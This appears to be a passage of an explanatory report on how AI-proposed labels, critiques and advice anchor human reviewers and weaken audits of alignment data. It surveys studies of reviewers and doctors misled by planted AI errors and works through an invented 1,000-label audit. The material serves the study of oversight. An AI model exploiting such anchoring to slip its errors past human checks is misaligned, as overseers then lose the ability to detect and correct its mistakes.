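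Now suppose a better model knows everything the person knows and gets 95 per cent of the other questions right. The model scores 97 per cent both alone and with the person, who catches none of its mistakes. This is why Recchia and colleagues say that the strategy stops providing meaningful oversight as models improve. In an alignment audit, a reviewer who used this strategy would correct labels that were obviously wrong and approve all the doubtful ones, including those that depended on what "harm" means.

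The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the same pattern could appear even if cross-examination helped. The strategy also can't explain the result on the other test, QuALITY, where the questions were about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. People couldn't have known those answers in advance, yet they still did better with the chatbot than they or the chatbot did alone, and the length of the conversation made no clear difference.

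Recchia and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment with 192 online workers, who could question GPT-3.5 freely but could not search the web. Workers who only had this conversation got 69 per cent of the questions right, significantly fewer than the model's 75 per cent. In 72 conversations, a worker correctly answered a question that the model had got wrong when the researchers first asked it. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, the worker caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or did both. Questioning can expose errors, but looking for contradictions won't reveal a mistaken definition that the model applies every time.

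### When a model points out the flaws

A critique might seem less likely to cause deference than a proposed answer, because it gives reviewers reasons to doubt the output and may make them look harder. In two projects with models that are now old, OpenAI found that critiques helped people spot more flaws.

In the earlier project, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked paid labellers to list everything wrong with short summaries of stories and articles. Some labellers worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a model and could click on one to copy it into their list. Some summaries came from the model and some from people, including people who had deliberately hidden a flaw for others to find.

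| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Complaints that the summary's author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The first row is good evidence that critiques helped, because the people who hid the flaws knew what the flaws were. The second row suggests that labellers didn't become much less careful about which complaints they made. But they made more complaints, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary, based on the published averages.

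Saunders and colleagues worried that labellers who saw many critiques would sometimes accept bad ones, so they added the hidden flaws. They had no such check for the model's own summaries, where the lower ratings could reflect real faults, persuasive complaints or both. Labellers edited only 15 per cent of the critiques they copied into the human record, leaving the rest in the model's words.

The later project used data much closer to what an alignment audit examines. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise ChatGPT's answers, which were mostly computer code. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. Some wrote their own critiques, and others started from a form that CriticGPT had filled in.

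Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. They often deleted its comments, and they added comments less often than they kept or deleted them. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than critiques people wrote alone, so the contractors had removed some of the model's bad complaints and left others in.

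McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, they showed its critique to another contractor, who agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a rating that low only 6 per cent of the time.

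Some of that difference must come from how the answers were selected, since the 24 per cent covers only those in which CriticGPT claimed to see a fault. The rest could be because the critiques helped people find real errors or because they led people to see errors that weren't there, and we can't tell which from the second contractors' ratings. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases while adding "new consistent biases" to the labels, which could make the resulting model worse.

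### What the critique leaves out

A critique can also lead to errors of omission, when a reviewer checks only the faults it lists and misses others. Even a reviewer who rejects every point in the critique may have examined only the parts of the answer it discusses.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) test this idea most directly in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted faults in small programs, such as an incorrect number base or a comment that didn't match the code, and asked 29 developers to review the programs. The developers reviewed some programs from scratch and others starting from a ChatGPT review, which they could edit, delete or extend.

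On average, developers kept 89 per cent of the issues ChatGPT had raised. Its reviews contained 42 per cent of the planted faults, yet developers who started from them typically finished with 50 per cent, the same as developers who worked alone. Developers who started from the reviews would have finished with 71 per cent if they had also found half of the faults ChatGPT missed.

That figure is probably too optimistic, because ChatGPT may have found the easy faults that people would have spotted anyway. But other results also suggest that the developers did less searching of their own. Their final reviews listed 11.8 issues on average, 7.1 from ChatGPT and 4.7 they had added themselves, while developers who worked alone found 7.7. Most of the extra issues ChatGPT raised were minor. Two outside developers rated them less serious than the planted faults, and slightly less serious than the extra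 issues people had found unaided.

Tufano and colleagues also found that developers who saw ChatGPT's review concentrated on the lines it had flagged, while those who worked alone commented on a wider range of lines. This is only weak evidence that the review made developers read the other lines less carefully, because people who started from the same review and kept most of it would comment on many of the same lines even if they had read the whole program carefully. The review didn't save time, so the developers weren't simply approving it. They seem to have spent much of their effort understanding and checking ChatGPT's comments.

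A much smaller study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) found a similar narrowing in people's judgments. Four people read the same AI-written critique before rating a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people in each group, the closer agreement could be chance, but the researchers call it an open question how to write critiques that help people without anchoring them too strongly.

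An experiment on code supports the idea that a critique can narrow a reviewer's search, although it can't rule out every other explanation. The idea is still a conjecture for alignment labels. The effect could be stronger there because a reviewer can't run tests on an answer about a flatmate, as they could on a program. It could also be weaker because the answer is only a few sentences long, so a reviewer can easily read all of it.

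### One critic or two

If a single critique influences people by giving them only one side, a second model that argues the opposite might correct this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared a single critique with opposing arguments from two models in experiments with 507 people, who judged statements about little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft.

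Each person first chose between a true and a false statement. In the debate condition, they then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements. In the other condition, they questioned a single copy that was told to defend one of the statements, and the assigned statement was false about half the time. This second condition is close to a test of misleading criticism, although the model was defending a claim instead of criticising someone's work.

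The debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, a significant improvement. Accuracy barely changed among people who heard from a single adviser, going from 51 to 49 per cent. Someone who always believed the adviser would have scored about 50 per cent. However, the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished only nine points apart, a gap that chance could produce in groups of this size.

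The preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues also suggests that hearing both sides helps. Half of the 192 workers read an argument for each answer before they questioned the model. Their odds on the model's original answer then rose about threefold, compared with fivefold among the other workers, and they were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. But the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and the improvement in overall accuracy was too small to be significant. The workers who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, probably because the model was usually right and they trusted it less.

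Two-sided arguments don't always help. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment, people were no more accurate with arguments for both sides than when working alone. The three experiments differ in too many ways to say why. For the flatmate message, a second critic could at least point out that the guideline may not count embarrassment as harm, a point that might be missing from a one-sided critique.

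## Are experts less affected?

Most of the people in these experiments were crowdworkers or were working outside their own field. Trained reviewers might be harder to mislead. Medicine is a good field in which to test this, because doctors have years of training and researchers can often compare their answers with a known diagnosis.

Expertise can mean several things in an audit. A reviewer may know the subject, as a debt lawyer would know whether the flatmate message makes a lawful threat. They may have practice at the task, after labelling thousands of messages under the same guideline. Or they may know how the model fails, for example that it tends to count embarrassment as harm. A reviewer can have any one of these kinds of expertise without the others.

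### Radiologists and planted mistakes

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers then planted wrong suggestions on 12 of the other 40.

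| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a test with only correct suggestions would have missed the difference between them. When the suggestions were wrong, experience clearly helped, but even the best group misrated more than half of the mammograms. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated the risk, which is like approving the label "harmful" on an acceptable message.

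Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have misrated without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also warns against applying the figures directly to medical practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, or bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans. They read each scan once alone and once with a commercial AI system's markings, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the system marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The three least experienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spot in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 with the marking on the screen. Among the three moderately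 experienced radiologists, the number fell from 18 to 14, a change that could be chance, and among the three very experienced ones it stayed at 19.

With three people in each group, one unusually careful reader could change the result a good deal. Two of the radiologists also said that legal worries would make them follow up an AI finding they doubted. For a similar reason, reviewers who must justify every disagreement with a model might approve labels they doubt.

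Experts may find it harder to notice what a system has left out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 experiment in which ten readers examined mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with AI markings. When the system had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 per cent with the markings. When it had raised a false alarm, the share of cases they correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 per cent.

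If readers had simply become less willing to flag anything in the second round, both changes would have followed. But eye tracking also showed that readers looked slightly less often, and for slightly less time, when the system had missed a cancer. That is consistent with readers searching less carefully where the screen showed no warning. If so, a critique that omits an answer's worst fault could mislead a trained reviewer too.

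### Doctors who consult language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

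Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in half of the cases scored 73.3 per cent. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment, and presumably about twice as large in the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT.

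Every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the result compares bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows how much a comparison with no advice can matter. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in all of them but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8 per cent of consultations if they could see it and in 38.8 per cent if they couldn't. Most of that agreement would have happened without the assistant. The remaining 17 points could be its influence, although the difference was not statistically significant.

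Doctors can also go wrong when they check the model's sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors, only three of whom were still in specialist training. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations. They judged whether each source supported the model's answer, and they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

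In 48 cases, the doctor had started with the right answer and the model had given a wrong one. Doctors who thought none of the sources supported the model kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The citations may not have caused all of that difference, because a doctor who already found the model's answer convincing might have read its sources more generously. Still, these doctors had the training to evaluate the sources and had committed to an answer first, and they gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases.

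*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. The form of GPT-4's advice made a large difference to them. When GPT-4 was wrong, those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation followed it 25 to 31 per cent of the time, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so 30 per cent of the time. Among those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, 63 to 80 per cent of answers matched the wrong diagnosis at the top.

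GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so some of that gap may come from the cases themselves. Step-by-step reasoning also raised overall accuracy by 12 points compared with no AI, much as explanations helped people with the LSAT questions. Both general radiologists and specialists working on cases from their own field did better with it than with the list, so the way the advice was presented mattered even to people who knew the subject well.

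### Experts who wrote the definitions

Unlike most of the medical questions, the task in *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) had no reference answer. Four policy experts read interviews about AI policy in India and listed the topics in them. Two worked without GPT-4's suggestions and produced a joint list of 27 topics. The other two started from the suggestions, mostly merged or removed topics instead of adding their own, and finished with 12. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, with definitions. GPT-4 had missed five of these entirely, including "Policing & Surveillance", which the experts insisted on keeping.

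Each expert then labelled two new interviews using the final list, one alone and one with GPT-4's proposed labels. Excluding one person who was interrupted, the experts worked at 96 words a minute alone and 225 with the labels. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from .44 to .72.

These experts seem to have moved towards the model about as far as crowdworkers did. Based on the average precision and recall that Choi and colleagues report, GPT-4's F1 score against the experts' labels was about .50 when the experts worked alone and .75 when they saw its labels. On the New York quotes, the crowdworkers' labels had raised GPT-4's score from .47 to .79. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the policy experts had agreed on the definitions themselves, an advantage the crowdworkers lacked.

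The experiment involved only four people, and some of the change may have been an improvement, because GPT-4 could have reminded them of topics they had overlooked. The final list also included many of GPT-4's own topics. Even so, the result suggests that a model's reading of an alignment guideline could influence the people who write it.

Experts in other professions also seem to be affected. Choi and colleagues cite Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler (2001), who found that judges anchored on early information when sentencing. They also cite Haque and colleagues (2024), whose law enforcement participants stayed with a mapping algorithm's first output even after the researchers repeatedly suggested looking at other options. The experienced developers who reviewed code and the experienced contractors who used CriticGPT also kept some of the model's poor criticisms.

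### Which kind of expertise helps?

Doctors usually gain knowledge and practice together, so it is hard to tell which one makes them less likely to follow bad advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compared ten junior radiology residents with ten senior ones who had completed a placement in breast imaging. The residents read written cases that came with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Misleading estimates reduced the junior residents' rate of choosing the right next step from 77.3 to 45.3 per cent, but the senior residents' rate only from 90.7 to 89.3 per cent. The placement may have protected the senior residents, but they also had more years of general training and may have found the cases easy enough to manage without the estimate.

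Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked at experience and confidence separately. Their 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Researchers often measure the influence of such advice with the formula

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*),

where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. A reviewer who would have given an answer 4 out of 10 for harm, but settles on 6 after seeing the model's 8, has a *w* of (6 − 4) / (8 − 4), or .5. A reviewer who ignores the model has a *w* of 0, and one who adopts its score has a *w* of 1.

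Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Experts relied on the AI's estimate less if they had more professional experience or were more confident when working alone. Relying on the AI's estimate may give a pathologist a more accurate number, but a reviewer who did the same in an audit would partly be checking the model against itself.

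Practice alone may offer less protection. The fact-checkers who returned for the third wave of the Google DeepMind experiment had become more accurate, but the assistant's full display still made them less accurate than practised fact-checkers who worked without help.

A reviewer can also be wrong to resist a model. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), professors who disagreed with an AI switched to its diagnosis 66 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for senior residents and 80 per cent for junior ones. But when the professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final answer was right in only 11 of 26 cases.

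Experts don't always defer more to a machine than to a person. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that second readers of breast scans had about twice the odds of deciding correctly when a wrong first opinion came from an AI rather than a colleague. But final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8 per cent, against 85.0 per cent when a colleague did), because the AI raised more false alarms.

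#### Knowing where the model goes wrong

General training about AI did not prevent the harm in the Pakistani trial. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. More specific information helped in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two AI-trained doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a reliability score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers calculated these scores by averaging ratings from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

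The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case-by-case warnings together, so it can't show which one helped. The warnings seem more likely to have helped, because a benchmark figure doesn't indicate which recommendations to doubt.

Doctors may not acquire this knowledge just by working with a system. In Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, doctors treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as either more sensitive or less sensitive to a medicine. The treatment results showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, but the doctors struggled to learn this.

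Of the three kinds of expertise, information about the model's reliability therefore has the best experimental support. The evidence for knowledge and practice comes mainly from comparing people with different amounts of experience. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. But these people may also differ from others in other ways, such as their attitudes to AI, which predicted how many errors people missed in the emissions experiment.

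### Expertise without an answer key

A doctor can sometimes learn from a biopsy or a later scan that a diagnosis was wrong. Reviewers of alignment data usually learn only whether other people agree with them, and those people may have seen the same proposed label. After thousands of messages, a reviewer could become skilled at applying the model's definition of "harm" without finding out that it differs from the guideline's.

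Subject knowledge should help auditors most in catching slips. A lawyer could quickly reject a rationale that called a mention of small claims court an unlawful threat. But legal training would not settle whether the guideline counts embarrassment as harm. Only the people who wrote the guideline may be able to answer that.

The traffic lights might also work less well for such questions. In the medical trial, other models judged recommendations that contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. If several models share a broad reading of "harm", they could all give a green light to the wrong label on the flatmate message. It would be more useful to warn auditors that this model tends to count embarrassment as harm, but someone would first have to discover that by comparing the model's labels with judgments it had not influenced.

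## What does a reviewer's agreement prove?

Developers who audit alignment data usually end up with an agreement rate, such as "reviewers approved 95 per cent of the labels". The rate depends on how often the model is right, but also on how often the reviewers notice when it is wrong. Let *e* be the share of proposed labels that are wrong, *d* the reviewers' detection rate, and *f* their false-alarm rate, meaning the share of correct labels that they flag by mistake. The share of all labels that they flag is then

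*a* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same equation to cases where a model judges and people supply the right answers. In an audit, people do the judging, so their mistakes distort the result.

An auditor knows *a* but not the other three quantities. Suppose reviewers flag 5 per cent of the labels. If they caught every error and flagged nothing else, the model's error rate is 5 per cent. If they caught one error in ten and raised no false alarms, it is 50 per cent. If every flag was a false alarm, it could be zero.

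### An invented audit of 1,000 labels

In this invented example, a model labels 1,000 messages as "harmful" or "not harmful", and 200 of the labels are wrong by the standard of the people who wrote the guideline. Blind reviewers label the messages themselves, and any model label that differs from theirs is flagged. They flag 75 per cent of the wrong labels and 5 per cent of the correct ones. Anchored reviewers, who see the model's labels first, flag 45 per cent of the wrong labels and 3 per cent of the correct ones. Blind reviewers would have the same rates if they accepted four labels in ten without judging them.

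| | Blind reviewers | Anchored reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Correct labels flagged | 40 | 24 |
| All labels flagged | 190 | 114 |
| Apparent error rate | 19.0% | 11.4% |
| Wrong labels missed | 50 | 110 |

The model looks much better in the anchored audit, although its labels are the same in both. The blind reviewers' figure is close to the true 20 per cent partly by luck, because their 40 false alarms nearly offset the 50 errors they missed. Something similar happened with the verifiers who checked death certificates. If only 50 of the 1,000 labels were wrong, the same blind reviewers would flag about 85 and make the model look worse than it is.

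An auditor might check the reviewers by sending the labels they flagged to an expert. The expert would find that 79 per cent of the flags were justified for both the blind reviewers (150 of 190) and the anchored reviewers (90 of 114). The difference between the two groups lies entirely in the labels they approved, which auditors have less reason to recheck.

### What one approval is worth

A *likelihood ratio* measures how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. For an approval, it compares how often reviewers approve correct labels with how often they approve wrong ones:

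(1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*).

This ratio is .95 / .25, or 3.8, for the blind reviewers and .97 / .55, or about 1.8, for the anchored reviewers. A reviewer who copies the model approves everything, so the ratio is 1 and the approval provides no evidence.

Multiplying the ratio by the odds that a label was right before review gives the odds that it is right after the reviewer approves it. In the example, 800 labels are right and 200 are wrong, so the odds start at 4 to 1. A blind reviewer's approval raises them to about 15 to 1, so 94 per cent of the approved labels are right. An anchored reviewer's approval raises them to about 7 to 1, or 88 per cent. The copier's approval leaves them at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

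An anchored approval is therefore still evidence, but weaker than it looks. The auditor can't tell how much weaker from the approvals alone, because the record looks the same whether a reviewer judged a correct label carefully or approved it with little scrutiny.

### Adding more reviewers

Developers often ask three people to check each label and accept the majority's verdict. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, the majority catches an error with probability

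3*d*² − 2*d*³.

Taking the majority vote of three reviewers raises the blind reviewers' detection rate from .75 to .84, but lowers the anchored reviewers' from .45 to .43. It also removes most of the false alarms, which had partly offset the missed errors in the count of flagged labels. A majority of three anchored reviewers would flag only 87 of the 1,000 labels, so the model's apparent error rate would fall from 11.4 to 8.7 per cent.

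In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that each member votes independently and is right more than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which jurors must be right more than half the time both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. The anchored reviewers don't meet the stricter condition, because they are right less than half the time when a label is wrong. They judge 87 per cent of all labels correctly only because most labels are right. A very large panel of them would approve nearly every wrong label.

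Independence is also hard to achieve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, keeping voters apart isn't enough, because any shared influence, such as a misleading witness, tends to make them wrong together. A proposed label can influence reviewers in the same way even if they never speak to one another.

The damage depends on whether the anchored reviewers accept the same labels without judging them. Suppose each reviewer accepts a random 40% of labels this way, independently of the others. All three will then approve 33 of the 200 wrong labels. If they all accept the same 40%, perhaps because those labels sound more plausible, all three will approve 82. Three blind reviewers with independent errors would all approve only 3.

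Unanimous approval by three people therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 55 if they are blind, 5.5 if they are anchored on different labels, and 2.2 if they are anchored on the same ones. When they share the same labels, the second and third reviewers add little to the first one's 1.8. A majority vote would then catch 51 per cent of the errors, and adding more reviewers could never raise that above 60 per cent. The figure of 55 is optimistic, because some messages are confusing enough to mislead several blind reviewers.

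### Why Cohen's kappa rises

Researchers often treat a high Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement corrected for chance, as a sign that labels are reliable. Suppose half of the 1,000 messages are harmful, and the model and the reviewers make mistakes equally often in both directions. Chance alone would then produce 50 per cent agreement. The blind reviewers agree with the model on 81 per cent of the labels, so kappa is

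(.81 − .50) / (1 − .50) = .62.

The anchored reviewers agree with the model 88.6 per cent of the time, and kappa rises to .77, but they are less accurate than the blind reviewers (87 per cent against 91).

Anchoring can also raise agreement between reviewers. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, two blind reviewers will agree on 85 per cent of the labels, with a kappa of .70. Two anchored reviewers who accept the same 40 per cent of the model's labels will agree on 91 per cent, with a kappa of .82. Schroeder and colleagues point out that researchers who treat such agreement as a sign of quality must be confident that the model understands the labels better than people do.

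Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, separate the agreement that comes from accuracy from the agreement that comes from shared mistakes. Let *t* be the model's accuracy and *r* the reviewers'. When there are two possible labels, with mistakes equally common in both directions, the agreement rate is

*tr* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *r*) + *J*.

The first two terms add up to the agreement expected if the model's errors were independent of the reviewers', and *J* is the rest. In the invented audit, the first two terms total 75 per cent for the blind reviewers and 72 per cent for the anchored ones, who are less accurate. *J* rises from 6 percentage points for the blind reviewers to 17 for the anchored ones, which accounts for the whole rise in agreement.

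*J* can be above zero even when reviewers haven't seen the model's labels, since people and models may mislabel the same ambiguous message. Cheng and colleagues recommend a kappa of at least .5 between model and human labels, because they found that shared errors had little effect on their comparisons above that level. But their analysis assumes that people and the model label separately. The anchored reviewers' kappa of .77 is well above .5 because they saw the model's labels first.

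An uneven mix of labels can also keep kappa low. Suppose two reviewers each mark 5 per cent of the messages as harmful and agree on 94 per cent of all messages. They would agree on 90.5 per cent by chance alone, so kappa is only .37. With an even mix of labels, the same 94 per cent agreement would give a kappa of .88. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found high agreement but low kappa between models that judged a very uneven set of labels. A developer who compares two audits by their kappas may therefore be measuring a change in the mix of messages as well as any effect of anchoring.

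The effect of seeing the model's labels can also vary widely between texts. Among the policy experts that Choi and colleagues tested, the increase in kappa ranged from .09 to .48 across the four interviews.

### Correcting the error rate

If an auditor knows how often reviewers catch errors and raise false alarms, they can rearrange the audit equation to find the true error rate:

*e* = (*a* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

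Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. The blind audit gives (.19 − .05) / (.75 − .05), or 20 per cent. The anchored audit gives (.114 − .03) / (.45 − .03), also 20 per cent. An auditor can get a correct estimate from anchored reviewers, but only by knowing how they perform while anchored. An auditor who corrected the anchored audit using the reviewers' blind test results would get 9.1 per cent, which is further from the true 20 per cent than the uncorrected 11.4.

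To estimate *d* and *f*, the auditor needs a *calibration set* of items whose right labels are already known. Reviewers check these items under the same conditions as the rest. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains the need for such a set when the judges are models. If a model gets only 5 per cent of its labels wrong, the auditor must establish the right answer for about 1,000 random items to find 50 errors for the set.

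Even with 50 errors, if anchored reviewers catch 45 per cent, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 59 per cent. The corrected error rate would then be between 15 and 30 per cent, even if the auditor knew *a* and *f* exactly. For blind reviewers who catch 75 per cent, the corrected rate would be between 17 and 24 per cent. The correction divides by *d* − *f*, so it becomes unstable when reviewers flag wrong labels hardly more often than right ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes this problem for model judges.

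If reviewers copy everything, *d* and *f* are both zero and the formula gives no answer. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which a model judge that checked other AI systems' handling of transactions reported no failures in a batch. Without independent human data, that result put no limit on the true failure rate. An auditor who knew that reviewers caught 75 per cent of errors could conclude from 1,000 unflagged labels that the error rate was probably below 0.4 per cent. Without that knowledge, the same result could come from perfect data or from reviewers who never disagree.

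The calibration set must also contain the kinds of error it is used to correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the researchers used a model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. In the calibration set, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. But the calibration set had no pairs in which both comments were written by people. The researchers assumed that the rates would also apply to such pairs, which they describe as plausible but untested.

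The same problem could arise with alignment labels if reviewers catch slips more often than differences of interpretation. Suppose the 200 errors in the invented audit consist of 50 slips, of which anchored reviewers catch 90 per cent, and 150 differences of interpretation, of which they catch 30 per cent. The overall detection rate is still 45 per cent. An auditor who tested the reviewers only on slips would put 90 per cent into the formula and estimate an error rate of 9.7 per cent, less than half the true rate. Slips are easier to collect for such a test because everyone can agree that they are wrong.

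### Using a few human labels to correct many

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to estimate an average for the whole dataset, such as the share of harmful answers, using a small sample labeled by people. The method takes the model's average over the whole dataset and subtracts the average difference between the model's labels and people's labels in the sample. It needs no assumption about how good the model is. If the model marks too many answers as harmful, the excess will show up in the sample and the subtraction will remove it.

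Suppose a model marks 40 per cent of 100,000 answers as harmful. In a random sample of 1,000, it marks 41 per cent, and reviewers who haven't seen its labels mark 28 per cent. Subtracting the 13-point difference from 40 gives an estimate that 27 per cent of all 100,000 answers are harmful. If the reviewers see the model's labels first and mark 35 per cent, the difference is only 6 points and the estimate becomes 34 per cent.

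The anchored estimate will also look more precise. The width of its confidence interval depends mainly on how much the difference between the model's label and the reviewer's varies across items. Suppose the blind reviewers disagree with the model on 17 per cent of the sample and the anchored reviewers on 8 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is then about 27 per cent ± 2.4 points for the blind labels and 34 per cent ± 1.7 points for the anchored ones. If reviewers copied every label, the method would return the model's own 40 per cent ± 0.3 points.

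The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the human labels in the sample are right, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call "gold-standard" data. Later versions multiply the model's labels by a number λ, which can be lowered if those labels are unreliable. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the model is biased. But setting λ to zero, which removes the model's labels from the formula, doesn't remove their influence on what the reviewers wrote down.

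Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, tested a closely related method on human labels that contain mistakes. In their simulations, two coders checked a tenth of 50,000 items, and the researchers used the coders' labels to estimate how strongly a characteristic of the items was related to the true label. In all three scenarios, the estimate based on the coders' majority label was at least 0.4 below the correct value of 1. Each scenario was run 1,000 times, and none of the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the correct value. A majority vote couldn't correct the error because both coders tended to mislabel the same difficult items.

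The method did better at estimating a simple share, presumably because mistakes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The estimates were off by less than one percentage point, although the intervals contained the true value only 43 to 82 per cent of the time. The simulated coders made ordinary mistakes and had not seen the model's labels. Mistakes caused by anchoring on those labels are less likely to cancel out, since they all favour the model's labels.

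Chew and Williams get accurate estimates by having an expert decide the correct labels for a random sample of the checked items, including some on which the coders agree. If experts looked only at disagreements, they would miss errors that both coders had approved. The method depends on the expert being right, and Chew and Williams show that any bias in the expert's labels passes into the final estimate. An expert who had seen the proposed labels could therefore reintroduce the anchoring.

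*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) combines three or more imperfect labels for each item and estimates how accurate each source is from the pattern of agreement among them. The sources can have very different error rates, but their errors must be unrelated once the analyst has accounted for the true label and observable features of the text, such as its difficulty. Three reviewers who saw the same suggestion would probably violate that condition. An analyst could account for the suggested label, which is on record, but would find it harder to measure how persuasive each label had been.

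### What if the model is better than the reviewer?

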